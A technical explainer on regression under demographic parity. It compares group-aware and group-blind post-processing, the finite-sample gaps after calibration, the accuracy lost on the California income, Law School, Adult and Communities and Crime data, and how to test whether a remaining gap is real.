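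If the outcomes for the eight people equal the unconstrained predictions exactly, the errors in the two groups must add up to at least 3.77. The group-aware recipe reaches this lower bound, with an error of 1.89 in each group. A predictor that doesn't use group membership may be unable to reach it. In the single-feature example, the lower bound is 0.29, but the best strictly fair group-blind predictor has errors of 0.28 in A and 0.125 in B, which add up to 0.40.

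For the whole population, Zhao's bound is the smaller group's share times the W2 distance. When B's share is 5%, the bound for the eight people is only 0.19, while the best group-aware predictor's error is 0.82. Because a low overall error can hide a large error in the minority group, Zhao recommends averaging the two groups' errors with equal weight.

The bound for relaxed parity subtracts both the permitted W2 distance ε and twice the sum of the errors that remain in each group without a fairness constraint. This makes it uninformative for most noisy outcomes. If noise contributes a variance of 10 in each group of the running example, those errors sum to 6.3, and the bound is negative even when ε = 0.

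Zhao also makes an informal claim that is not true in general: when features and group together determine the outcome, fairness reduces a predictor's accuracy more if the predictor has access to group membership than if it does not. In the single-feature example, both unconstrained predictors are perfect, but strict parity increases error by 0.021 with group membership and by 0.047 without it. The two sets of available predictors still differ under parity, contrary to Zhao's argument, because a group-aware predictor can treat two people with the same features differently and still satisfy parity.

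The statement does hold in other cases. Suppose two equally large groups have the same features, but one group's outcomes are always 2 higher. The best group-blind predictor has a mean squared error of 1 and already satisfies parity, so requiring parity doesn't increase its error. The best group-aware predictor fits perfectly without the requirement, and parity raises its error from 0 to 1. Among strictly fair predictors, the best group-aware one always has a total error at least as low as any group-blind one, because a group-aware predictor can ignore group membership.

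### Is a group-blind predictor really blind?

The best group-blind predictor depends on features only through η and Δ, and Δ is an estimate of group membership. Divol and Gaucher conclude that the predictor indirectly treats people differently by group, which is what the ban was meant to prevent. It can also give weight to otherwise irrelevant facts that help to identify a person's group. If two applicants have the same expected earnings but one lists a hobby that is more common among men, their scores differ, and their predicted salaries may differ too.

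Chzhen and Schreuder object that such guessing harms people who resemble the other group. They construct a group-blind predictor that satisfies parity and moves predictions equally far, in mean square, in both groups, but they argue against using it in practice because of this harm. They think a predictor with access to group membership can avoid the problem.

A developer who has an imperfect proxy for group membership, such as a guess based on surnames, can include it as a feature if the law allows. The same formulas then apply, and the solution approaches the group-aware one as the proxy improves. In the single-feature example, the group-aware rule raises the prediction for a member of A with x = 0.6 to 0.7, while the group-blind rule lowers it to 0.475 because most people with that value of x belong to B.

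## Does the balance set on a sample hold for new people?

The formulas for the best fair predictors use each group's true distribution of predictions, which a developer has to estimate from a sample. An adjustment that makes two groups' distributions match in that sample makes them match only approximately among later applicants.

### The plug-in recipe

When group membership is available at prediction time, Wang and colleagues estimate the best predictor in four steps.

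1. Train an ordinary regression model on one part of the data.
2. Score a separate calibration sample with this model and sort the scores within each group. The sorted scores form the group's estimated quantile function.
3. Adjust the quantile functions with the rule for the chosen distance and tolerance.
4. Score each new person, find the share of the same group's calibration scores that are no higher, and read the prediction from the group's adjusted curve at that rank.

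Suppose the eight people are the calibration sample and λ = 0.25 with a squared W2 penalty. A new person in group A has a score of 8. Three of A's four calibration scores (2, 4 and 7) are at or below 8, so this person's rank is 0.75 and the prediction is 6. Anyone in A with a score of at least 7 but below 10 also gets 6. Chzhen and Schreuder instead average the person's own score, 8, with the estimated strictly fair prediction, 5. This gives 6.5, and it gives people in A with different scores different predictions. With thousands of calibration scores, the two methods give nearly the same predictions.

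A flexible model usually fits its training data more closely than new data, so ranks estimated from the training scores would be wrong for new people. The calibration sample therefore has to be separate from the training data. Under squared error, steps 2 to 4 use no outcomes, so the calibration sample can include people without recorded outcomes.

A poor model doesn't prevent parity, because the recipe ranks people by the model's own scores, however inaccurate they are. Errors in the model mainly reduce accuracy.

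### Why does a gap remain?

If the calibration sample happens to contain unusually high scorers from group A, new members of A get ranks, and therefore predictions, that are too low. Group B's ranks also have errors, and the two sets of errors don't cancel.

A short calculation gives the size of the problem under strict parity. At a true rank of u, the estimated rank has a variance of u(1 − u)/n, where n is the number of calibration scores from that group. Averaged over all ranks, this is 1/(6n). If the common predictions are spread evenly over a range R, the expected squared W2 distance between the groups among new people is therefore

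R²/6 · (1/nA + 1/nB).

The table uses a range of 6, or 60,000 dollars.

| Calibration members of A | Calibration members of B | Typical W2 distance among new people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.35 (3,500 dollars) |
| 190 | 10 | 0.79 (7,900 dollars) |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.11 (1,100 dollars) |
| 1,900 | 100 | 0.25 (2,500 dollars) |

The remaining gap depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. In the last row, adding 900 people to A would hardly change the gap, while adding 900 to B would more than halve it.

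Wang and colleagues found such gaps in a simulated classification task with 4,000 people, 30% of them in the calibration sample. Before any adjustment, the largest rank gap between the groups' scores on new data was 1.93, measured in log-odds. Adjustment reduced it to 0.32 with a tolerance of zero and to 1.26 with a tolerance of 1.11, both above the tolerance set. The numerical method did not cause this, since in the paper's two-group regression simulations the adjusted curves never exceeded the limit by more than about 10⁻¹⁴ on the calibration sample.

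Sampling error can only widen the gap under strict parity, because a distance cannot fall below zero, but with a positive tolerance it can widen or narrow the gap. In one of the regression simulations, a W2 tolerance of half the original distance removed almost half of the gap on new data, on average over 50 samples. The accuracy loss was about a quarter of the loss under strict parity, as the population formula predicts. Even when the average gap matches the tolerance, the gap exceeds it in many individual samples.

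### Parity that is exact on average

Chzhen and Schreuder propose a randomised version of the recipe that achieves exact parity at any sample size and with any model. They split each group's calibration sample in half, estimate ranks from one half and quantile functions from the other, and break ties at random.

If the first half contains N members of a group, a new member is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 positions among them. Each position corresponds to an equal slice of the interval from 0 to 1, and the method picks a random point within that slice as the new member's rank. Ranks are therefore spread evenly from 0 to 1 in every group. The method then uses the same curve for all groups to turn ranks into predictions, so the predictions have the same distribution in every group.

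The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration samples the developer might have drawn. Some samples favour A and others favour B, and these errors cancel only across samples. A lender that calibrates once and then scores a million applicants uses a single sample, so one group may do slightly better throughout.

Chzhen and Schreuder measure accuracy by the average absolute distance from the best strictly fair predictor. They show that, up to a constant, this distance is at most the model's own average absolute error plus a term of order √(K/N), where K is the number of groups and N is now the total calibration sample size. The bound assumes that the unconstrained predictions in each group fill an interval without sparse stretches, because quantiles are hard to estimate in ranges that contain few people's scores.

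### A floor under the error

More data cannot remove the whole accuracy loss. Chzhen and Schreuder prove a minimax lower bound, which is a limit on the worst-case performance of every possible method. Let U be the unconstrained predictor's unfairness (p1 · p2 · D² for two groups) and α the share of U that the user allows. Any method that reliably meets this limit must, in some populations and with positive probability, have an excess risk of at least

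the larger of δ and (1 − √α)² · U.

Here δ is the smallest estimation error that any method could guarantee from the same amount of data without a fairness limit. Adding a limit cannot make estimation easier, so δ still applies. The second term is the error that the fairness limit adds even for someone who knows the population exactly.

For the eight people with α = 0.25, the fairness limit adds 0.89 to the lowest achievable risk. If δ is 0.1, collecting more data cannot bring the excess risk below 0.89, but if δ is 2, estimation error sets the bound and the fairness limit doesn't raise it. A developer with little data may therefore conclude that the fairness limit barely affects accuracy, and discover the loss only when the dataset grows.

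Chzhen and Schreuder show that the bound is achievable, up to constant factors, in a linear model with p normally distributed features, where the K groups differ only in their intercepts. The estimation error is then of order

σ² · (p + K)/n,

where σ² is the noise variance and n is the sample size, plus a term that depends on the required confidence. The numerator, p + K, is the number of coefficients to estimate.

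### Ten features and five groups

To meet the limit reliably in this model, Chzhen and Schreuder fit it by least squares and then shrink the differences between intercepts slightly more than the population formula requires. Let u be the weighted standard deviation of the estimated intercepts, which estimates √U, and let a be a margin for estimation error. The share of each intercept gap that they keep is

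√α · (1 − a/u),

or zero if a is larger than u. The remaining unfairness is α · (u − a)². With high probability √U is at least u − a, so the limit holds. A naive estimator leaves out the margin and keeps √α of each gap.

They compared the two in a simulation with 10 features, five groups of 100 people and a noise variance of 1. The oracle in the table uses the true model. The other figures are averages over 50 simulated samples.

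| Unfairness allowed (α) | Limit | Unfairness: cautious | Unfairness: naive | Excess risk: oracle | Excess risk: cautious | Excess risk: naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 1.20 | 0.93 | 1.21 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.56 | 2.02 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

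Allowing 20% of the original unfairness, or about 45% of the original distance, cuts the oracle's excess risk from 2.00 to 0.61. The naive estimator's excess risk is 0.13 higher because it has to estimate the model, and the cautious estimator's margin adds another 0.13. That margin keeps the cautious estimator's unfairness well below the limit of 0.40, with an average of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The naive estimator's unfairness averages exactly 0.40 and exceeds the limit in almost half of the samples.

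In the last row, the margin also makes the cautious estimator remove about a fifth of the unfairness, even though the user asks for no improvement.

Chzhen and Schreuder found the proven margin too pessimistic, so the simulation uses a smaller one. At 95% confidence, the proven margin would have left an unfairness of about 0.015 in the second row, which is almost strict parity. The theorem would also need a sample of more than 3,000 people, not 500. The cautious estimator's good results here therefore come from an experiment with a well-behaved model, not from the proof, and a developer with messier data should check whether the limit holds for new people.

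### How fast do the estimates improve?

Wang and colleagues prove a convergence rate that doesn't require a linear model. The mean squared error of the estimated fair quantile functions is of order

ρ² + 1/n,

where ρ is the trained model's root-mean-square error as an estimate of η and n is the size of the calibration sample. Once 1/n is much smaller than ρ², a larger calibration sample barely helps, and only a better model improves the result.

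The rate depends on several assumptions. The number of groups is fixed, and each has a positive share of the population. Within each group, the unconstrained predictions fill an interval, with a density that stays above a positive minimum and below a finite maximum. The training and calibration samples are independent, and the model's error shrinks in every group. Finally, the expected loss is known, curves upwards by at least a fixed amount as the prediction varies, and has a slope that changes smoothly with the score. Squared error satisfies this last condition. The density condition is more doubtful for salaries, which often have a long, thin upper tail.

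The result covers the quantile functions but not the last step of the method. Predictions for new people also depend on estimated ranks, and Wang and colleagues prove only that the error in these predictions eventually disappears, not how fast.

Fukuchi (2025), in *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing*, asks whether any other strictly fair method could do better than post-processing. The paper measures error relative to the best strictly fair predictor, which excludes the accuracy that any strictly fair method must lose. The remaining error comes from the ordinary regression in each group and from estimating how to move each group's scores to the barycentre. If the regression error is larger, post-processing the best ordinary regression method is optimal up to a constant factor, so a developer can concentrate on the ordinary model.

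Fukuchi requires exact parity only in the limit of unlimited data, so the result allows gaps like those in the calibration table. Fukuchi also assumes that the developer knows nothing in advance about how the groups are related, though such knowledge can be valuable. In *Demographic Parity Constrained Minimax Optimal Regression under Linear Model*, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2022) find an error of order dM/n under strict parity, where d is the number of features and M the number of groups. With 10 features and five groups, dM is 50, the number of slopes in a model that fits every group separately. Chzhen and Schreuder's shared slopes reduce the corresponding number to 15.

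For predictors that don't use group membership, *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* proves that FairReg's errors in both fairness and accuracy shrink in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of unlabelled people it processes. Halving these errors therefore takes four times as many people. The guarantee also depends on good estimates of the outcome and of group membership, and adding unlabelled people does not improve those estimates.

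### What do small groups do to the estimates?

Suppose a developer fits separate linear regressions with 10 features to 950 members of A and 50 members of B, and the noise variance is 1. The estimation error is about 10/950 ≈ 0.01 in A and 10/50 = 0.2 in B, which is 19 times as large. The average error is only 0.02 when the groups are weighted by population share, but 0.105 when they are weighted equally.

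The weights also affect how well the developer can estimate the adjustment. Fukuchi's bound divides each group's sample size by its weight and uses the smallest value as the effective sample size. With population shares as weights, this value is 1,000 for both groups. With equal weights, the smallest value is 50/0.5 = 100, for the minority. Equal weights give a minority more influence, but they also make the result depend heavily on its few members.

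Chzhen and Schreuder repeated their simulation with groups of 5, 45, 100, 100 and 250 people and found that the imbalance had almost no effect on average performance. However, their risk measure gives the group of five a weight of only 1%, so errors in that group barely change the average. The standard error of that group's intercept is about 0.45, compared with 0.06 in the largest group. Developers should therefore report errors and gaps for each group separately.

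### Choosing λ from data

Before a developer can choose λ, someone has to decide how large a gap is acceptable, or how much accuracy to give up to reduce it. The developer cannot choose λ by minimising the error on validation data, because that error is usually lowest with no penalty.

For two groups and a squared W2 penalty, D and the group shares determine the whole trade-off curve. The developer can therefore estimate them from the calibration sample, draw the curve, pick a point, and convert it to a first estimate of λ. A margin for error makes the choice safer. In the running example, halving a distance of 3.77 takes λ = 0.25. If the estimate of 3.77 could be too high by 0.4, the developer should aim for a distance of half of 3.37, which takes λ ≈ 0.31.

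The next step is to try several values of λ on validation data not used for training or calibration. This takes little computation, since every candidate is an average of the same two predictions. A reasonable rule is to choose the smallest λ that keeps the gap below the limit after allowing for sampling error. Wang and colleagues also recommend choosing the tolerance on validation data, because loosening it always lowers the loss on the calibration sample but doesn't always improve accuracy on new people.

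The gap for the chosen λ will look slightly too small on the validation data because the developer chose that λ partly for its good result there. A final test sample gives an unbiased check.

### Is the remaining gap real?

Two finite groups almost never have identical distributions of predictions, even if the model satisfies parity exactly. With 100 people in each test group and predictions spread evenly over a 60,000-dollar range, chance alone typically produces a measured W2 distance of about 3,500 dollars between the groups.

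A permutation test shows how large a gap chance can produce. It shuffles the group labels many times, recalculates the gap each time, and counts how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. Before any adjustment, the group averages among the eight people differ by 3.25, or 32,500 dollars. Of the 70 ways to label four of the eight as A, 14 give a difference at least that large, so the p-value is 0.2. Eight people are too few to establish even a gap of this size. The same procedure works for W2 or the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. The Anderson-Darling test is another option for comparing whole distributions.

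Li and colleagues propose a test based on the smallest change to the data that would make the model fair. Features and outcomes may change, but group membership may not. For a linear model and equal averages, their formula simplifies to p1 · p2 · gap² divided by the sum of the squared slopes. After scaling for sampling error, the slopes cancel and the statistic is

gap² / (VA/nA + VB/nB),

where VA and VB are the variances of the predictions within the groups. Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. In this case the method is the ordinary large-sample test for a difference between two means, so it is more useful for nonlinear models and for criteria that compare errors.

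On synthetic data, Li and colleagues' test wrongly flagged fewer fair models than permutation tests did. One possible reason is that a permutation test can flag a model because the groups' predictions differ in spread, even when their averages are equal. Flagging such a model is a mistake only if the criterion is equal averages rather than strict parity.

Significance depends on sample size as well as on the gap. Suppose the predictions have a variance of 4.3 in each group, as they do for the eight people under strict parity, and the averages differ by 0.5, or 5,000 dollars. With 100 people in each group, the statistic is 2.9 and the model passes, but with 400 it is 11.6 and the model fails. If the test sample has 190 members of A and only 10 of B, a model with a gap of 13,000 dollars can pass. A model therefore passes more easily when one group is small, even though the calibration is least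 reliable for small groups.

Testing for exact equality makes even less sense under relaxed parity, which leaves a gap on purpose. The test should check whether the gap exceeds the tolerance. Li and colleagues' version with a tolerance doesn't test this, because it limits each group's average loss rather than the difference between the groups. For a difference in averages, a one-sided confidence limit is enough. With 100 people in each group and a measured difference of 5,000 dollars, the 95% upper limit is about 9,800 dollars, just within a tolerance of 10,000.

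## How much accuracy do strict and relaxed parity cost on real data?

With two groups and a group-aware predictor, strict parity should add p1 · p2 · D² to the mean squared error, and keeping a share κ of the gap should add (1 − κ)² times that amount. Closing half the gap should therefore add a quarter as much error as closing all of it. Both formulas assume that the developer knows the populations exactly, so experiments are needed to test how well they hold for trained models and new people.

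### A simulation with a known answer

For the first of their two regression simulations, Wang and colleagues drew 50 samples of 2,000 people. The two groups were equally large and differed at nearly all ranks. The outcome depended on three of the five features, plus noise with variance 1. The groups' intercepts were 1 and 3. The slopes were 2, 1 and 0.5 in one group and 1, 2 and 0.5 in the other. The two groups' expected outcomes have almost the same spread, so D is almost exactly 2, the difference between the intercepts. By the formulas, strict parity should add 0.25 · 2² = 1 to the error, and closing half the gap should add 0.25.

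They trained the model on 40% of each sample, calibrated the adjustment on 30% and tested it on the rest. With a W2 tolerance of half the original distance, the gap among new people averaged 1.07 and the mean squared error was 1.55. The formula predicts a quarter of the accuracy loss under strict parity, and the measured loss was close to that. The second simulation had a similar pattern.

The advantage of relaxing parity depends on measuring accuracy by squared error. In the simulated yes/no task with 4,000 people, 76.7% of classifications were correct before adjustment, 74.6% at an intermediate tolerance, and 70.2% under strict parity. The intermediate tolerance removed about 42% of the gap that strict parity removed and caused about 32% of the accuracy loss. Under a quadratic law, it would have caused less than 20% of the loss.

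### Incomes in California

Wang and colleagues ran a test on 207,019 records of working adults in California from the US Census Bureau's 2018 American Community Survey. A gradient-boosting model, which combines many decision trees, predicted the logarithm of income from nine features, including age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. Race defined the two groups, White and non-White, and the adjustment used it, but the model did not use it as a feature.

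Accuracy is measured here by R², the proportion by which a model's squared error is lower than that of a constant prediction. Without adjustment, R² was 0.5817. Strict parity lowered it by 0.0078, so the model kept almost 99% of its advantage over a constant prediction. Mean squared error rose by about 1.9%. The original W2 gap was 0.19 on the logarithmic scale, so predicted incomes at the same rank typically differed by about 21% between groups. Strict parity removed more than 90% of this gap in predictions for new people.

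With a tolerance of 14/29 (about 48%) of the original gap, the model recovered 61.4% of the accuracy lost under strict parity. The quadratic law predicts 1 − (15/29)² ≈ 73%.

Much of the shortfall comes from how the method maps ranks to predictions. Whenever the W2 adjustment is active, reading predictions from the adjusted curve at estimated ranks loses a little accuracy, even if the curve has barely changed. When the tolerance equals the full original gap, the program skips this step and returns the original predictions. R² therefore jumps from 0.58086 to 0.58167 as the tolerance rises from 28/29 of the gap to all of it. Under the quadratic law, that last increase in tolerance would add only about 0.00001.

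Wang and colleagues warn against attributing the whole jump to relaxed fairness. If the rank step loses the same accuracy at every tighter tolerance, about 0.0008 of the 0.0078 is unrelated to parity. The half-gap tolerance then recovers about 69% of the remaining loss, much closer to 73%.

Leaving race out of the model may explain some of the rest. The quadratic law describes adjustments to the best group-aware predictor, where a very small adjustment hardly changes the error. But if non-White adults earn less than a model without race predicts for them, raising their predictions moves those predictions further from their recorded incomes, and the error grows in proportion to the adjustment, even when the adjustment is very small. Nobody has tested this explanation on the Californian data. All the results come from a single random split, so a difference of a few percentage points may be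 partly due to chance.

A W1 tolerance gave almost the same results as W2, recovering 61.6% of the lost accuracy at 14/29 of the gap. The original distances were close, at 0.1865 for W1 and 0.1900 for W2, which means the gap is nearly the same at every rank. Subtracting a fixed amount from every gap therefore has almost the same effect as shrinking every gap by a fixed proportion. The choice between W1 and W2 would matter more for data like the eight people, whose gaps range from 1 to 6.

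With White, Black and Asian adults as three separate groups, the sample has 172,850 people. The largest gap, between Black and Asian adults, was 0.279, or about 32% in predicted income. Strict parity reduced the largest gap among new people by 71%, to 0.082, and lowered R² by 0.0099. It removed a smaller share of the gap than with two groups and lost more accuracy.

Part of that accuracy loss again comes from the numerical method for three groups rather than from parity, because the method does not recover the original model even at the loosest tolerance. R² also dipped slightly at some looser tolerances instead of rising steadily.

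### Three datasets without group membership

Generali Lince and colleagues compared group-blind methods on three standard datasets:

- Law School has 20,649 students from 163 US law schools, about 85% of them White. The model predicts first-year grades, and the groups are White and non-White.
- Communities and Crime has 1,994 US communities. The model predicts the violent crime rate, and the groups depend on whether a community's largest racial group is White.
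- Adult has 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, 67% of them for men. The groups are men and women, and the model predicts age, because the dataset's usual target is a yes/no question about income.

Hardly anyone needs predicted ages to have the same distribution for men and women, so the Adult dataset is more useful for testing the algorithms than for informing policy.

They rescaled every outcome to run from −1 to 1, trained on 80% of the data and averaged the results over 10 random splits. The table shows the main comparison, which used linear and logistic regression, with each method at its strictest setting. One of the two proxy methods applies the group-aware recipe to guessed groups, and the other averages the recipe's outputs, weighted by group probabilities.

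| Method | Adult: added error | Adult: W2 gap left | Law School: added error | Law School: W2 gap left | Communities: added error | Communities: W2 gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAUST | 6% | 7% | 5% | 11% | 90% | 9% |
| FairReg | 6% | 23% | 6% | 41% | 100% | 17% |
| FRAPPÉ | 6% | 10% | 52% | 68% | 137% | 35% |
| Proxy, guessed group | 0% | 85% | 3% | 37% | 71% | 23% |
| Proxy, weighted average | 0% | 110% | 2% | 46% | 49% | 27% |
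| Group-aware recipe | 1% | 6% | 3% | 11% | 64% | 13% |

FAUST leaves the smallest W2 gap of the group-blind methods on every dataset. This measure favours FAUST over FairReg because only FAUST works with W2. The two are about equal on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. FAUST leaves 18% of the original distance on Communities and Crime and FairReg leaves 16%, while both leave 17% on Adult.

The proxy methods add little error mainly because they leave much of the gap in place. On Adult, guessing the group removes only 15% of the gap, and the weighted average widens it. A bank that relied on a proxy of this quality might believe it had achieved parity when its model had barely changed.

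The difference in accuracy between FAUST and FairReg is less certain. In another benchmark, Generali Lince and colleagues used three kinds of unconstrained model. On Communities and Crime with linear regression, FairReg had a slightly lower error than FAUST, at 0.043 against 0.045, which reverses their order in the table. The group-aware recipe had an error of 0.050, although in theory the best group-aware predictor cannot do worse than a group-blind one under strict parity. With only 1,994 communities, estimation error can easily outweigh such differences. FAUST's smaller W2 gap is more consistent, at 0.031 against 0.073 with linear regression, 0.024 against 0.051 with random forests and 0.029 against 0.051 with gradient boosting.

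The results for relaxed parity are curves of error against the gap between groups. FAUST with a squared W2 penalty stayed close to the group-aware curve. The proxy method's curve was worse than FairReg's on Communities and Crime.

### Is the fair model still better than a constant?

A constant prediction satisfies parity perfectly without using any data about individuals, so a fair model should at least have a lower error than the constant. On Communities and Crime, the constant has a mean squared error of 0.055 and unconstrained linear regression has 0.022, an improvement of 0.033. The next table shows the added errors as shares of that improvement.

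| Method | Mean squared error | Share of the improvement lost |
|---|---|---|
| Group-aware recipe | 0.036 | 43% |
| FAUST | 0.042 | 60% |
| FairReg | 0.044 | 67% |
| FRAPPÉ | 0.052 | 91% |

FRAPPÉ thus loses nearly all of the model's accuracy advantage over the constant prediction, and a third of the gap still remains. In the benchmark with three kinds of model, its error was 0.055 or 0.056 for each, no better than the constant prediction.

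On Law School, the constant's error is 0.0101 and the unconstrained model's is about 0.009. Features such as admission test scores and college grades explain only about a tenth of the variation in first-year grades, so there is little accuracy to lose. FAUST's 5% increase in error removes between a quarter and four fifths of the model's advantage over the constant. The range is wide because the published error of 0.009 is heavily rounded. FRAPPÉ's error is about 0.014, with 68% of the W2 gap still in place, so a school would get better predictions than FRAPPÉ's, and full parity, by predicting the average grade for everyone.

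Percentage increases in error can also make the loss of accuracy look worse than it is when the original model is very accurate and the adjusted one is still useful.

### A surprise on total variation

Generali Lince and colleagues trained some versions of their method with a squared W2 penalty and others with a total variation penalty. The W2 versions achieved better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, even when fairness was measured by total variation. In theory, the total variation versions should do at least as well on that measure, because their penalty targets it directly.

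One likely reason is that the test measured something slightly different. It sorted predictions into 50 bins and compared the groups' shares in each, so two predictions in the same bin counted as identical. Moving predictions closer together, as W2 does, therefore helps even if they never match exactly. The smoothing in FAUST's last step may also matter.

Changing the number of bins to 20 or 100 changed the measured total variation considerably but not the ranking of the methods. The result favours W2 for practical use, since few people care whether two salaries match exactly, but it does not refute the theory of the exact penalty.

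### Run times

The average training times, in seconds on an ordinary desktop processor, were as follows.

| Method | Communities and Crime | Law School | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAUST | 0.35 | 31 | 92 |
| FairReg | 9.8 | 110 | 160 |
| FRAPPÉ | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Proxy | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Group-aware recipe | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

The paper highlights that FAUST is up to 28 times faster than FairReg, but that figure comes from the smallest dataset. FAUST is 3.6 times faster on Law School and only 1.7 times faster on Adult. FairReg's time also depends on how many passes it makes over the data, which was 60 here.

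FAUST's run time rises steeply with sample size, from 15 seconds for 10,000 people to 100 seconds for 20,000 and about 45 minutes for 50,000. Matching within random batches is much faster. For 200,000 simulated people, it took 4.4 seconds with batches of 500 and 17 minutes with batches of 10,000, with almost identical mean squared errors of 4.131 and 4.127.

### Why does the price vary so much?

Strict parity nearly doubles FAUST's error on Communities and Crime but adds only about 5% on the other two datasets. The formula for the error that parity adds to a group-aware model, p1 · p2 · D², explains most of this difference. Dividing this added error by the unconstrained model's error gives the expected percentage increase.

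| | Adult | Law School | Communities and Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| W2 gap before adjustment (D) | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.310 |
| Mean squared error before adjustment | 0.016 | 0.009 | 0.022 |
| Product of the group shares | 0.22 | 0.13 | at most 0.25 |
| Added error by the formula | 0.8% | 1.1% | at most 109% |
| Added error, group-aware recipe | 1% | 3% | 64% |
| Added error, FAUST | 6% | 5% | 90% |

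The gap on Communities and Crime is about 11 times as large as on Law School, so its square is more than 120 times as large. The formula fits the measured group-aware accuracy losses fairly well, given that the errors on Adult and Law School varied by about 2 percentage points between random splits.

Generali Lince and colleagues explain the small increases similarly, but they use a bound under which the added error from strict parity should not exceed the squared W2 gap. This bound holds for group-aware predictors but is very loose, because the squared gap is multiplied by the product of the two groups' shares, which is never more than a quarter. It fails for group-blind predictors, as the example with one feature and two nearly identical groups showed. It also fails in their results on Adult, where FAUST's 6% increase in error is about 0.00096 and the squared gap is 0.00058.

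Not knowing the group also increases error by different amounts on different datasets. FAUST adds about six times as much error as the group-aware recipe on Adult, but less than twice as much on Law School. A plausible reason is that the features in Adult reveal less about group membership. The proxy's poor result on Adult also suggests this.

### The same dataset, different groups

Much of the research on fair regression uses the Communities and Crime dataset, but the published errors are not enough to rank the methods because the papers do not all compare the same groups. Generali Lince and colleagues separate communities by whether the largest racial group is White, while Charpentier and colleagues divide them almost evenly by the proportion of African-American residents. A mostly White community with a sizeable African-American minority can therefore belong to different groups in the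 two papers.

The definition of the groups affects how much accuracy strict parity loses through both the group sizes and the distance D. Berk and colleagues' split has about 400,000 pairs across groups, which implies groups of roughly 1,770 and 225 communities. For the same D, strict parity would lose about 2.5 times as much accuracy with the nearly even split as with theirs. D also changes, because each definition groups different communities together. One method can therefore appear to lose more accuracy than another just because it was tested with differently defined groups.

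Even papers that compare the same groups may scale outcomes differently. *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing*, which introduced FairReg, uses the same White and non-White split as Generali Lince and colleagues but scales outcomes from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1. A squared error of 0.04 on the wider scale is 0.01 on the narrower one. In that paper's own test, FairReg matched or beat the method of Agarwal and colleagues both on Communities and Crime and on Law School. Their algorithm ran for 13.5 hours and, unlike FairReg, could not learn from people without recorded outcomes.

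In their experiment on the crime data, Chzhen and Schreuder weight all groups equally, so errors in a small group count for more than they would if groups were weighted by population share. They measure unfairness by absolute distances at each rank, although their theory uses squared distances. Averaged over 100 random splits, adjusting a random forest gave a better trade-off at every level of fairness than adjusting a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts from the most similar communities. The adjusted forest also beat a linear model that shifts only the groups' intercepts. The linear model did reasonably well at moderate levels of fairness but could not reach very low unfairness, because shifting intercepts doesn't change the shapes of the distributions.

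The Law School data have the same problem. About 8% of the students are non-white in the version that Le Nhat and colleagues used, compared with about 15% here. For the same gap, strict parity loses almost twice as much accuracy with the larger minority, because the loss is proportional to the product of the group shares. A fair comparison of methods should use the same people, groups, weights and outcome scale, and report the gap before adjustment alongside the error.
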